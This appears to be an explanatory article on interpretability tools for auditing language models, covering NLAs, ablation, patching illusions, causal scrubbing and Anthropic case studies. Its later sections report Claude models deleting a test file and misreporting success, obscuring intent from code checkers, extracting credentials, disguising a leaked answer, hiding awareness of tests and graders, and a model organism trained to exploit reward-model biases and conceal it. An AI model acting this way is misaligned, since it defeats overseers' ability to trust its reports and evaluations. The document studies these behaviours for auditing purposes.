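|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

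The natural language autoencoder (NLA) that started from false summaries reconstructed the activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though over 99% of its claims were untrue. Reinforcement learning made this NLA only slightly more truthful and made the ordinary one less truthful. These results strongly support the warning in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction score doesn't make a description true.

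Much of the reconstruction may depend on a small part of the text. Descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last token of the passage, and Claude quoted that token correctly even when told to make only false claims. Earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two has little effect. The team therefore trained an NLA on summaries cut down to the last paragraph, and it reached a score of 0.67. Identifying the final words of a passage may be enough to reconstruct most of its activation, with the more interesting claims about what the model is considering adding little to the score. Alternatively, the false claims may differ from text to text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

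These experiments used a small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents. Even the ordinary NLA was much less accurate than Anthropic's for Opus 4.6, so the figures can't be applied directly to Opus. But the Opus NLA made far more true claims despite a lower reconstruction score (0.61 against 0.70), so the score is a poor way to compare NLAs or to check a single description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' conclusions about Claude depend mainly on other evidence, such as the malformed training examples they found after reading about the Russian-speaking user.

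### Information that may not fit into words

An activation could also contain something that the verbalizer can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which may be unable to name its trigger even when other methods can detect the trigger in the activations. They don't know how often this happens, but say it hasn't been an obstacle in their own audits. Because the verbalizer can miss things, an investigator shouldn't treat a topic's absence from the descriptions as evidence that the model isn't representing it.

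NLAs may be better than linear probes and sparse autoencoders at finding information that a model stores in a more complicated form than a direction. But a description covers only what one activation encodes, not which attention heads or earlier tokens put the information there, or which part of the activation led the verbalizer to mention it. If a description mentions that the user is Russian, an investigator still needs patching or attribution to find the component responsible.

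## Testing whether a located part causes the behaviour

Patching, attribution, model diffing and written descriptions all produce candidate causes of a bad answer, such as a head, a latent or a direction. Each candidate needs further tests, because a developer who acts on a wrong one may damage the model and leave the fault in place.

| Test | What a failure suggests | How a wrong candidate can still pass |
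|---|---|---|
| Removing the part reduces the behaviour | The behaviour doesn't depend on the part, or another part can do the same job | The removal damages the model so much that it can't show the behaviour |
| Adding the part to a good run produces the behaviour | The part needs help from others | A strong push produces the behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use |
| A random direction of equal size does neither | Any disturbance of that size has the effect | Random directions are too easy to beat |
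| Unrelated abilities survive | The part also does other work | The checks cover too few abilities |
| The result holds on new prompts | The candidate only fits the prompts that produced it | The new prompts are too similar to the old ones |

Random directions are a weak control. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so it hardly changes anything that later layers use. OpenAI used a stronger control, random latents from the same dictionary.

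### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a part tests whether the behaviour depends on it (necessity), and adding it tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency). As with patching in the two directions, a part can pass one test and fail the other.

A hypothetical model wrongly answers in Russian on 95% of a set of English prompts. Removing either attention head A or head B alone lowers the rate to 93%, but removing both lowers it to 10%. An investigator who tested only one head at a time would probably dismiss both. Neither head is necessary for most of the wrong answers because the other can replace it, but most of them require at least one of the two. The remaining 10% must come from other parts of the model.

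If adding heads one at a time to a good run doesn't reveal the parts responsible either, the investigator has to remove parts in groups, and the number of possible groups grows quickly. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which make 523,776 possible pairs.

Necessity is also a weak test for parts that the model uses for many tasks. If an early layer helps the model read any sentence, removing it will stop the Russian answers and all other sensible answers too.

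### Compensation after ablation

Backup can also appear to start only when part of the model is disrupted. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and used the logit lens to measure how much each layer directly promoted the model's top answer. They then replaced one attention layer's output with outputs from other prompts and measured again.

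In their examples, a later attention layer promoted the answer more strongly after the ablation, partly offsetting its effect. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally push the top answer down, did so less. The compensation surprised the researchers because they had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might lead it to develop backups.

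Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some later components always work against an earlier one, and that removing the earlier one ends this opposition without anything having to switch on. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the intervention because a single ablation can't distinguish this explanation from one in which later components do switch on.

Their task was to judge statements true or false. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the answer. The researchers moved these core neurons along a scale $\lambda$, where +1 is the normal activation, 0 is halfway between the activations for a true statement and its false counterpart, and -1 is the activation for the counterpart. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

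$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the component responds to them. If $\gamma$ is negative, the component contributes more as the core signal weakens, which looks like compensation. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from -2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. A component that switched on only after damage should have stayed flat before rising.

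The scale also shows why ablation can be hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false version. Setting it to 3, the midpoint, removes the signal. Setting it to 0 gives $\lambda = -1.5$, which goes beyond reversing the signal. The ablation has then added false information instead of only removing information.

The straight-line result covers one task in four models, plus seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small's two-name task, which is too little to show that all compensation works this way. But under either explanation, a small effect from ablating a part is poor evidence that the part is unimportant.

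### Patches that use a dormant pathway

Adding a part can mislead too, especially when the part is a direction that an algorithm has learned. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The network copies its input to its output through the third unit. The first unit changes with the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

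Now patch only the direction $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which excludes the third unit:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + d\,d^{\top}(h' - h)$$

An input of 1 gives $h = (1, 0, 1)$, and a second input of 5 gives $h' = (5, 0, 5)$. The patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to $h$, giving $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the second input. The patch uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second, something the network never does by itself.

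To look for this in GPT-2 small, the researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces the desired answer when patched. They were looking for the direction that encodes which of two names comes first. The percentages below show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name.

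| What they patched | Feed-forward block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | -8% | 123.6% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the feed-forward block's direction that the block's output matrix ignores, most of the effect disappeared. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. They also found a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't depend on anything the block had learned. The direction in the residual stream held up much better, and they recommend searching there because everything the model passes on at that token has to go through it.

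### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how a network spreads information over many units.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects correct answers. In the toy network, the third unit clearly carries the signal, but when they removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5. Their calculation left the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues expected to make the problem worse, but the patch then gives the full 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same calculation, because only one direction matters in a network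 with a single output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is sound.

Their objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch with the 46.7% effect in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of the answers. A patch can halve the logit difference without changing the model's answer, for example by lowering the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so a component that supplies half of it matters. In a second experiment about facts, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which makes overfitting more likely. The experiment with names doesn't have this weakness, because they tested the direction on new names, objects and sentence templates.

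The two groups mostly agree about the algebra but disagree about whether the block might contain two meaningful directions whose effects normally cancel, with the patch disturbing only one. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out but find it implausible, because the same argument would apply to almost every feed-forward block between two communicating parts of a model.

### How often the problem arises

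*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often push activations away from their normal values. This shift can be harmless or can activate hidden pathways, and the study offers no general way to tell which has happened.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters to test whether successful patches relied on them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and disabling them showed which patches had used them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", DAS readily used three of the four kinds of pathway, and 81 to 100% of its successful patches got most of their effect from the planted pathways. Measuring how far patched activations lay from normal ones did not identify these patches. On this task, they tended to lie closer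 to normal activations than the genuine patches did.

In unmodified models, Liu and Chen checked whether successful patches relied on later neurons going outside their normal ranges. At most 0.8% of ordinary DAS patches did, and no whole-activation patches did. The main exception came when they barred DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on such neurons. The low figures don't rule out reliance on unusual combinations of neurons. In models with planted pathways, the check caught 80 to 94% of cases where single neurons left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% of cases where each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

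A simple safeguard is to compare the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place, which requires no training. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction moves the output by 3 units and the whole activation moves it by 1, the other directions must together move it by about -2. This happened almost exactly in a small Qwen model judging a film review, just before the output. The usual DAS training objective rewards ever larger effects. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead removed most of the excess.

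The study recommends reporting the ratio of the learned direction's effect to the whole activation's effect. If patching the whole activation has no effect, even together with another part of the same layer, then an effect from patching the learned direction is not evidence that the model uses that place. But a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the direction is wrong. Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole activation, and it passed their other tests.

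### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers have often tried to confirm a location by editing the model there. Meng and colleagues, who had used causal tracing to locate facts in GPT-2 XL, could change a fact by editing the weights of one feed-forward layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) then showed that the location found by tracing did not predict where editing worked best. Edits could succeed even in layers that seemed not to store the fact. According to the study, even a successful edit at the suggested location doesn't show that the edit had to be made there, that it was the best option, or that stronger localisation leads to better edits.

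Makelov and colleagues later offered an explanation. The editing method changes a feed-forward block's output matrix from $W$ to

$$W' = W + a\,b^{\top}$$

so that for an activation $x$ the block adds $(b^{\top}x)\,a$ to its usual output. Patching one direction also adds a fixed vector, scaled by how much of some direction the activation contains. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the researchers found one-direction interventions that behaved very much like the edits. These almost completely stopped working without the part of the direction that $W$ ignores. An edit can therefore create a new pathway for the desired answer, whatever the layer stored before.

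For a repair, this may be acceptable. A developer who wants the model to stop giving the bad answer can choose whichever layer works best, as long as related answers and other abilities don't get worse. Makelov and colleagues mainly measured whether the model gave the new answer, so they provide little evidence about these side effects.

Developers use a diagnosis to predict where else a fault will appear and to look for the training data behind it, so a diagnosis has to meet a different standard from a fix. If a successful edit only overrides a fault that lies elsewhere, the original mechanism remains and may reappear on prompts where the override is too weak.

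### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far examine one part at a time, so they can't show that an explanation is complete. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method from an AI safety organisation, tests a whole hypothesis by replacing everything that it says shouldn't matter:

1. State which parts of the model matter and what information each one carries.
2. Replace every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with one from a randomly chosen prompt.
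3. Where a part supposedly carries only one piece of information, replace its activation with one from a different prompt that shares that information.
4. Run the model and measure how much of the original behaviour remains.

Suppose the hypothesis is that, when a model is asked for the capital of Japan, some heads make it name a capital and others supply facts about Japan. The investigator replaces the first group's outputs with those from a question about Korea's capital, and the second group's with those from a question about Japan's currency. Everything else comes from unrelated prompts. If the model still answers "Tokyo", the hypothesis has passed a demanding test. If it doesn't, the answer must also depend on information that the hypothesis left out.

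Redwood Research used the method to refine explanations of how a small language model performs induction and how a model checks whether parentheses balance. Applying it to a long, faulty answer would be much harder, because the investigator would need a hypothesis about almost everything that shaped the answer.

A vague hypothesis can pass too easily. For example, under the hypothesis that every part matters in every respect, the investigator can't replace anything, so the behaviour survives automatically. Tests for unnecessary parts help detect such hypotheses. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the connections in two published circuits made little difference to how well the circuits matched the model.

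### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a detailed explanation that passes the test may not be the only one that does. In the invented model with two Russian-answering heads, one explanation based on head A and another based on head B could each reproduce most of the behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

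In networks that computed simple logical functions, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm fitted, and a single algorithm could match different sets of directions. The field's usual standards therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation.

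Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Wu and colleagues had already argued that one computation can have several valid descriptions. For example, $x - x + x$ copies its input in two ways, and there may be no reason to prefer either. Makelov and colleagues instead rely on what else researchers know about a model. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks tend to do different kinds of work, so an explanation that mixes them arbitrarily is less plausible. Méloux and colleagues also discuss requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria.

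Explanations sometimes differ because they are based on different examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from variants of one task can share few connections, and that a circuit from one variant may work poorly on another. Its method therefore groups examples that the model seems to process similarly, then looks for a circuit in each group. Likewise, two prompts that produce the same wrong answer may do so for different reasons.

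No one can list every explanation for a language model's behaviour, so the small networks don't show how many there would be. An investigator can still look for an intervention for which two competing explanations predict different results, and run it. If they predict the same result for every intervention that matters for the repair, there may be no need to choose between them.

### Searching thousands of candidates

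If an investigator tests enough candidates, some will seem to affect the behaviour purely by chance. Suppose 10,000 latents have no effect on a behaviour, and the investigator accepts any whose measured effect is large enough that it would arise by chance only 5% of the time. About 500 will pass. The largest measured effect will probably be nearly four standard errors above zero, which would be strong evidence if that latent were the only one tested.

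The simplest way to check for latents selected by luck is to choose the few with the largest effects on one set of prompts, then measure their effects on another. A latent selected only by luck should have no effect on average on the second set. Real effects usually shrink too, because the latents with the largest measured effects in a large search tend to be real causes whose effects were also exaggerated by chance.

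The investigator should run the same search over the latents and the baseline random directions, then compare the best of each on new prompts. Comparing the best of 10,000 latents with one random direction is unfair, because the best of 10,000 random directions would also look good.

Ahmad and colleagues took several of these precautions. They chose their candidates from the models' weights alone, before running any interventions, and didn't change the list afterwards. They also used a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Of the 81 candidates that the core neurons could affect, 68 passed. The fitted lines predicted the results at two intermediate strengths that the researchers had held back. This supports the straight-line relationship, but it doesn't show that the same components matter in other tasks.

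Choosing the best layer, steering strength or wording of the grader's instructions is also a search, even when there is only one candidate direction. For example, Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported that a learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8% at its best layer, on a scale where patching the whole activation scores exactly 100%. *Whose Effect Is It?* repeated the experiment, allowing for the choice of layer, and found a score of 114.7%, but with a 95% range of 85.0 to 137.4%.

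## Cases where output audits and internal evidence were used together

The cleanest tests of what causes a behaviour use short tasks with one right answer, but developers checking a model before release start from messier material, often a handful of odd transcripts. The cases below all involve Claude models, and most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic chose which transcripts to include, and outsiders can't repeat the internal analysis because the models' weights are private.

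### English prompts answered in Russian

The early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian also switched to Spanish, Arabic and other languages. In one of the Russian cases, a person in distress wrote that their mother was asleep in the next room and they were drinking vodka at 3 a.m.

The internal evidence pointed to something earlier in the message than the word "vodka", which was the obvious explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that a description of the activation at the earlier word "next" already mentioned Russian. At "sitting", the description called the message broken English, "likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder latent that promotes words like "Russia" and "Moscow" also became active at "next". An early natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic called an activation oracle at the time, wrote the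 descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, so the switch to Russian didn't depend on that word. The rest of the message, including whatever else had suggested a Russian speaker, stayed the same, so this result doesn't show that the early representation caused the switch.

The same early references to the language of the eventual answer appeared in the NLA's output for all five conversations examined, which switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Other languages hardly appeared, so the NLA was not simply prone to mentioning foreign languages. But all five conversations contained a switch, so the comparison can't show how often the model represents a foreign speaker and still answers in English.

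Because the representation was so persistent and began before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected the fine-tuning data. Someone might have translated prompts into English and left the matching responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs could reduce its error by inferring a prompt's original language and answering in it. They later found training examples of this kind.

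The training examples are the strongest evidence in the case, because they don't depend on anyone's interpretation of an activation and the researchers had guessed beforehand what they would look like. But finding them doesn't measure how much of the switching they caused. Retraining the model without them would test that directly.

### A correct sum and a false report

Anthropic runs automated behavioural audits, in which one language model tests another in many scenarios and a grader reads the transcripts. These audits led to the rigged-tool case from the first section, in which Opus 4.6 reported the correct sum, 491, although the tool had returned 492. The system prompt stated that the user could not see tool outputs, but it also told the model to report them accurately.

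A reader could easily take this for a lie, and the first internal evidence seemed to support that reading. Latents related to bugs and deception were active in the transcript, so Anthropic investigated whether the model had meant to deceive.

An attribution graph suggested a different explanation. An "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result promoted the wrong answer, but an "ends in 91" feature was already active on the user's question, so the model had worked out the sum before it called the tool. When it wrote its answer, it attended to both results, but more strongly to its own.

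The timing was also evidence against planned deception. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only once the model had reached the false answer, and the deception latents activated after it. One description of the token after "491" reads "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that the number came from the earlier calculation and that the model detected the discrepancy afterwards.

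The lack of earlier references to deception is weak evidence by itself, since an NLA can miss things. The graph is stronger evidence because it identifies another cause that could have produced the number. But a graph of the token "491" doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the tool's result in the next sentence, once it represented its report as false. Suppressing the "ends in 91" feature and checking whether the model then reports 492 would test the explanation more directly.

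Anthropic's two accounts present the evidence in different orders. In the system card, the deception latents raised a suspicion that the graph then made less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the NLA produced the right hypothesis and the graph confirmed it. They use the case to recommend that an NLA suggest explanations and more resource-intensive methods check them. The system card also shows that a list of active latents can mislead investigators who don't check when the latents became active and what they affected.

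### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may leave nothing unusual in its transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and compared it with two older models. Anthropic printed the results:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
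| Correctly picked out the test from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests when asked, but it mentioned them less often. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that early versions of the model often did mention being tested. Apollo decided that its preliminary results could not provide much evidence about the model's alignment, and gave no formal assessment.

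The Institute's questions measured what the model could work out when prompted. To estimate what it represented while doing the tasks, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activations there. A language model judged whether each description referred to a test, and the researchers counted the model as aware in a transcript if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and their grades matched the automatic grader's 97% of the time.

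By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter summary of the work, gives rates of 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems.

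The researchers also checked transcripts from real use. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged fewer than 1% of conversations from Claude's public chat service.

With only 50 transcripts, the true rate for ordinary coding could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% is not clearly different. Counting a transcript as aware because of one description also magnifies errors. If the software wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The higher rates are harder to dismiss, but some of the descriptions for SWE-bench Verified only name the benchmark. A model can recognise the format of a famous test without suspecting a trap or writing different code.

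### Checks on the awareness measure

Nobody can observe a model's "beliefs" directly, so the researchers changed things that should affect whether the model believes it is being tested, then checked whether the measure changed as expected.

They first took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and its activations on a matched prompt, then used this difference to steer the model. Measured awareness rose on all six evaluations when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it, even on exam-style questions where the model never mentioned a test. This was partly to be expected, because the researchers had added a representation of testing to the same activations that the NLA then described. The result shows that the NLA can detect such a representation, but it is weaker evidence that the NLA's readings on the unsteered model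 are right.

In the other check, which changed only the text, Claude rewrote the user's prompts in eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise. The rewrite also removed the chemistry question's lettered options, so a measure that detects only exam formatting would have fallen too.

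The measure did worst on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. In this simulation, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, while the NLA's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across the blackmail transcripts, however, the model mentioned a test more often than the NLA measure detected one.

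This was the only one of the 16 evaluations where the model mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, so it was the best chance to compare the measure with explicit statements. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and 50 random tokens would mostly miss the short passage where the model voiced suspicion. Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the descriptions of tokens right beside these statements did not refer to a test either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the measure to compare evaluations and don't take a rate of 20% to mean that the model has a 20% belief that it is being tested.

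### Whether the suspicion changes behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that followed Opus 4.6, describes an attempt to find out whether the model's internal representation of a situation as a test affects its behaviour.

Anthropic measured the model's awareness of being tested in its behavioural audits, leaving out scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It found signs of awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In real coding sessions, the rate was seven in about 2,700 turns. A separate probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA.

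Both methods flagged some of the same conversations. In one, a simulated user of a fictional darknet shop tried to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused, citing nuclear proliferation as if the danger were real, while the NLA described the conversation as a safety evaluation. The model did not behave obviously better or worse in the scenarios that produced the most unspoken awareness of being tested.

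The researchers then steered an early version of the model away from the directions for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As a control, they used directions from irrelevant pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Steering against the three directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

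This suggests that suspecting a test makes the model behave somewhat better, and that ordinary audits therefore overstate how well it would behave with real users. Alternatively, the directions may also represent general wariness. A model that recognises a test may be more wary of the person it is talking to, and reducing that wariness could make it more willing to help with misuse in any setting.

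A repeat with Claude Opus 4.8 gave a less clear result. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, notes that one of the meaningless control directions reduced the model's mentions of testing about as much as the real ones did. The drop could therefore have come from disturbing the activations rather than from removing the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The critique also argues that, if this suspicion makes the model more honest, the model may be less honest in deployment than in tests.

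### Unspoken reasoning about graders

During training, software often scores a model's work, which can reward the model for meeting the software's criteria instead of the user's needs. Anthropic describes two cases in Mythos Preview where the outputs already looked suspicious.

The first case is the macro script from the first section, in which the "No_macro_used" variable served no purpose. The NLA's descriptions at this variable included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and speculation about what a grader would check. The model's text contained no reasoning about grading.

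In the second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It later reported that the five tests passed, without mentioning the deletion. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, and some mentioned a worry about being penalised for deleting tests.

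Other internal evidence gave only partial support. A latent for knowingly breaking rules became active as the model deleted the file, but the researchers found no latent for grader awareness. They trust the NLA here because its output mentioned grading so often, and they suspect that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the concept. They may be right, but the claim about graders still depends on one method.

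The descriptions could also have come from the text itself. A variable called "No_macro_used" in a script full of macros looks like an attempt to fool a checker, and the NLA's verbalizer could have produced that description from an activation that encodes little more than the name. In the second case, according to the system prompt, most of the model's reward came from making the failing tests pass. Anthropic did not test whether the grader representations affected the outputs in either case. The best causal evidence comes from the experiment with odd and even numbers, which used a different model, Opus 4.6, and an artificial task.

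Anthropic later estimated how common such reasoning was in Opus 4.8. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, the model's written reasoning in about 0.1% of training episodes included speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. The NLA's descriptions suggested some awareness of a grader in about 5% of the episodes sampled.

The two figures measure different things, since a model can be aware that its work will be graded without trying to exploit this. The critique instead compares the 0.1% with the rate of exploitative reasoning in the descriptions, about 0.5%. This comparison is also loose, because the 0.5% includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless and averages over different stages of training. However, Anthropic examined only a fraction of the tokens in each episode, so it may have missed some cases of awareness.

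Because of this finding, Anthropic changed one of its conclusions and now states that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to monitor for grader awareness.

### Rule-breaking that the model represents as wrong

Some early versions of Mythos Preview took drastic steps to finish a task. In one coding session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the signing credentials were missing. When the model reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system and tried to extract login tokens from another program's memory. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

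Weakening this latent and strengthening it both reduced the search for credentials, although strengthening it should have made the search more likely if the latent drove the behaviour in a simple way. With the latent weakened, the model never considered reading the memory and carried on by ordinary means, while with it strengthened, the model often called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong. An investigator who had only strengthened the latent might have concluded that it simply protects against this behaviour.

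To study destructive actions more generally, the researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action and had the model continue each one many times. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as caution had the opposite effect. Without steering, the positive directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think in similar transcripts. These two kinds of evidence agree, which makes the explanation more convincing, although reading the transcripts alone would hardly have suggested it.

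Internal evidence also helped to distinguish an accidental leak from the cover-up that followed. Anthropic had told the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model wrote a query that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked figure but widened the confidence interval, reasoning that this should look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying latents were active when it wrote the query, which suggests that the leak was accidental. Latents for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and latents for avoiding suspicion as the model chose the interval. The written reasoning already revealed the cover-up, so the internal evidence mainly helped to show whether the query was deliberate.

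### Starting from the activations

Anthropic also searched Mythos Preview's training transcripts in the opposite order, starting with the model's internal activity and then examining the text. It chose latents for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and flagged transcripts where one of them was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People then read the most worrying groups.

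One flagged transcript came from a coding task that required the model to delete some files. A bug in the training environment had left out the deletion tool, so the model emptied the files instead. As it considered doing this, a latent for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The solution was valid, and a check of the finished work would probably have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way but never trained the model directly on the latents' activity.

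The researchers had less success in finding what training had changed inside the model. They compared the final model's behaviour with its behaviour before post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Cheating on tasks and acting beyond the user's instructions had increased, while deception and destructive actions had fallen slightly. But the effects of individual latents often changed during training, and shifts in their activity did not clearly match the changes in behaviour. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases and commands worked better, turning up examples that had directly reinforced the unwanted behaviour.

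### Effects on the overall safety assessment

These findings have influenced Anthropic's understanding of particular faults more than its overall judgements. It released Opus 4.6 after concluding that none of the problems it had found should affect deployment. It restricted access to Mythos Preview largely because of the model's hacking ability, and still described the model as the best-aligned it had trained.

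Anthropic kept its assessment of alignment risk unchanged for Opus 4.8. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes the assessment as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". Anthropic again reports that Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June 2026, has significant awareness of tests and graders but does not always put this awareness into words. It also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions while representing them as transgressive.

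An unchanged verdict can be reasonable, since a model can represent a grader or a test without doing anything harmful. But outsiders have little independent evidence to judge it by. In the Opus 4.8 audits, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 did much of the questioning and scoring. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* warns that agreement between these closely related models may reflect shared assumptions. The same warning applies to NLAs, because their verbalizers start as copies of the models they describe.

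## How much internal access helps an auditor

An auditing game can measure how much tools for examining a model's internals help an auditor. One group trains a model to have a specific flaw, and another group investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. The organisers can compare how often auditors with different tools find it. Anthropic's investigations of its own models don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows what the same people would have found without the tools.

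### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. The target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 mentioned earlier, which exploits flaws in reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the target, describe how Anthropic built it. The training text included invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models were said to share. These included a harmless preference for recipes that include chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor, which could hurt someone. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

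An auditor who talks to this model may soon notice some odd habits. To win, the auditor has to work out that these habits all come from the model doing whatever it believes a reward model would score highly. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and left five biases out of the later training. The finished model exploited those five as well, so it had probably learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

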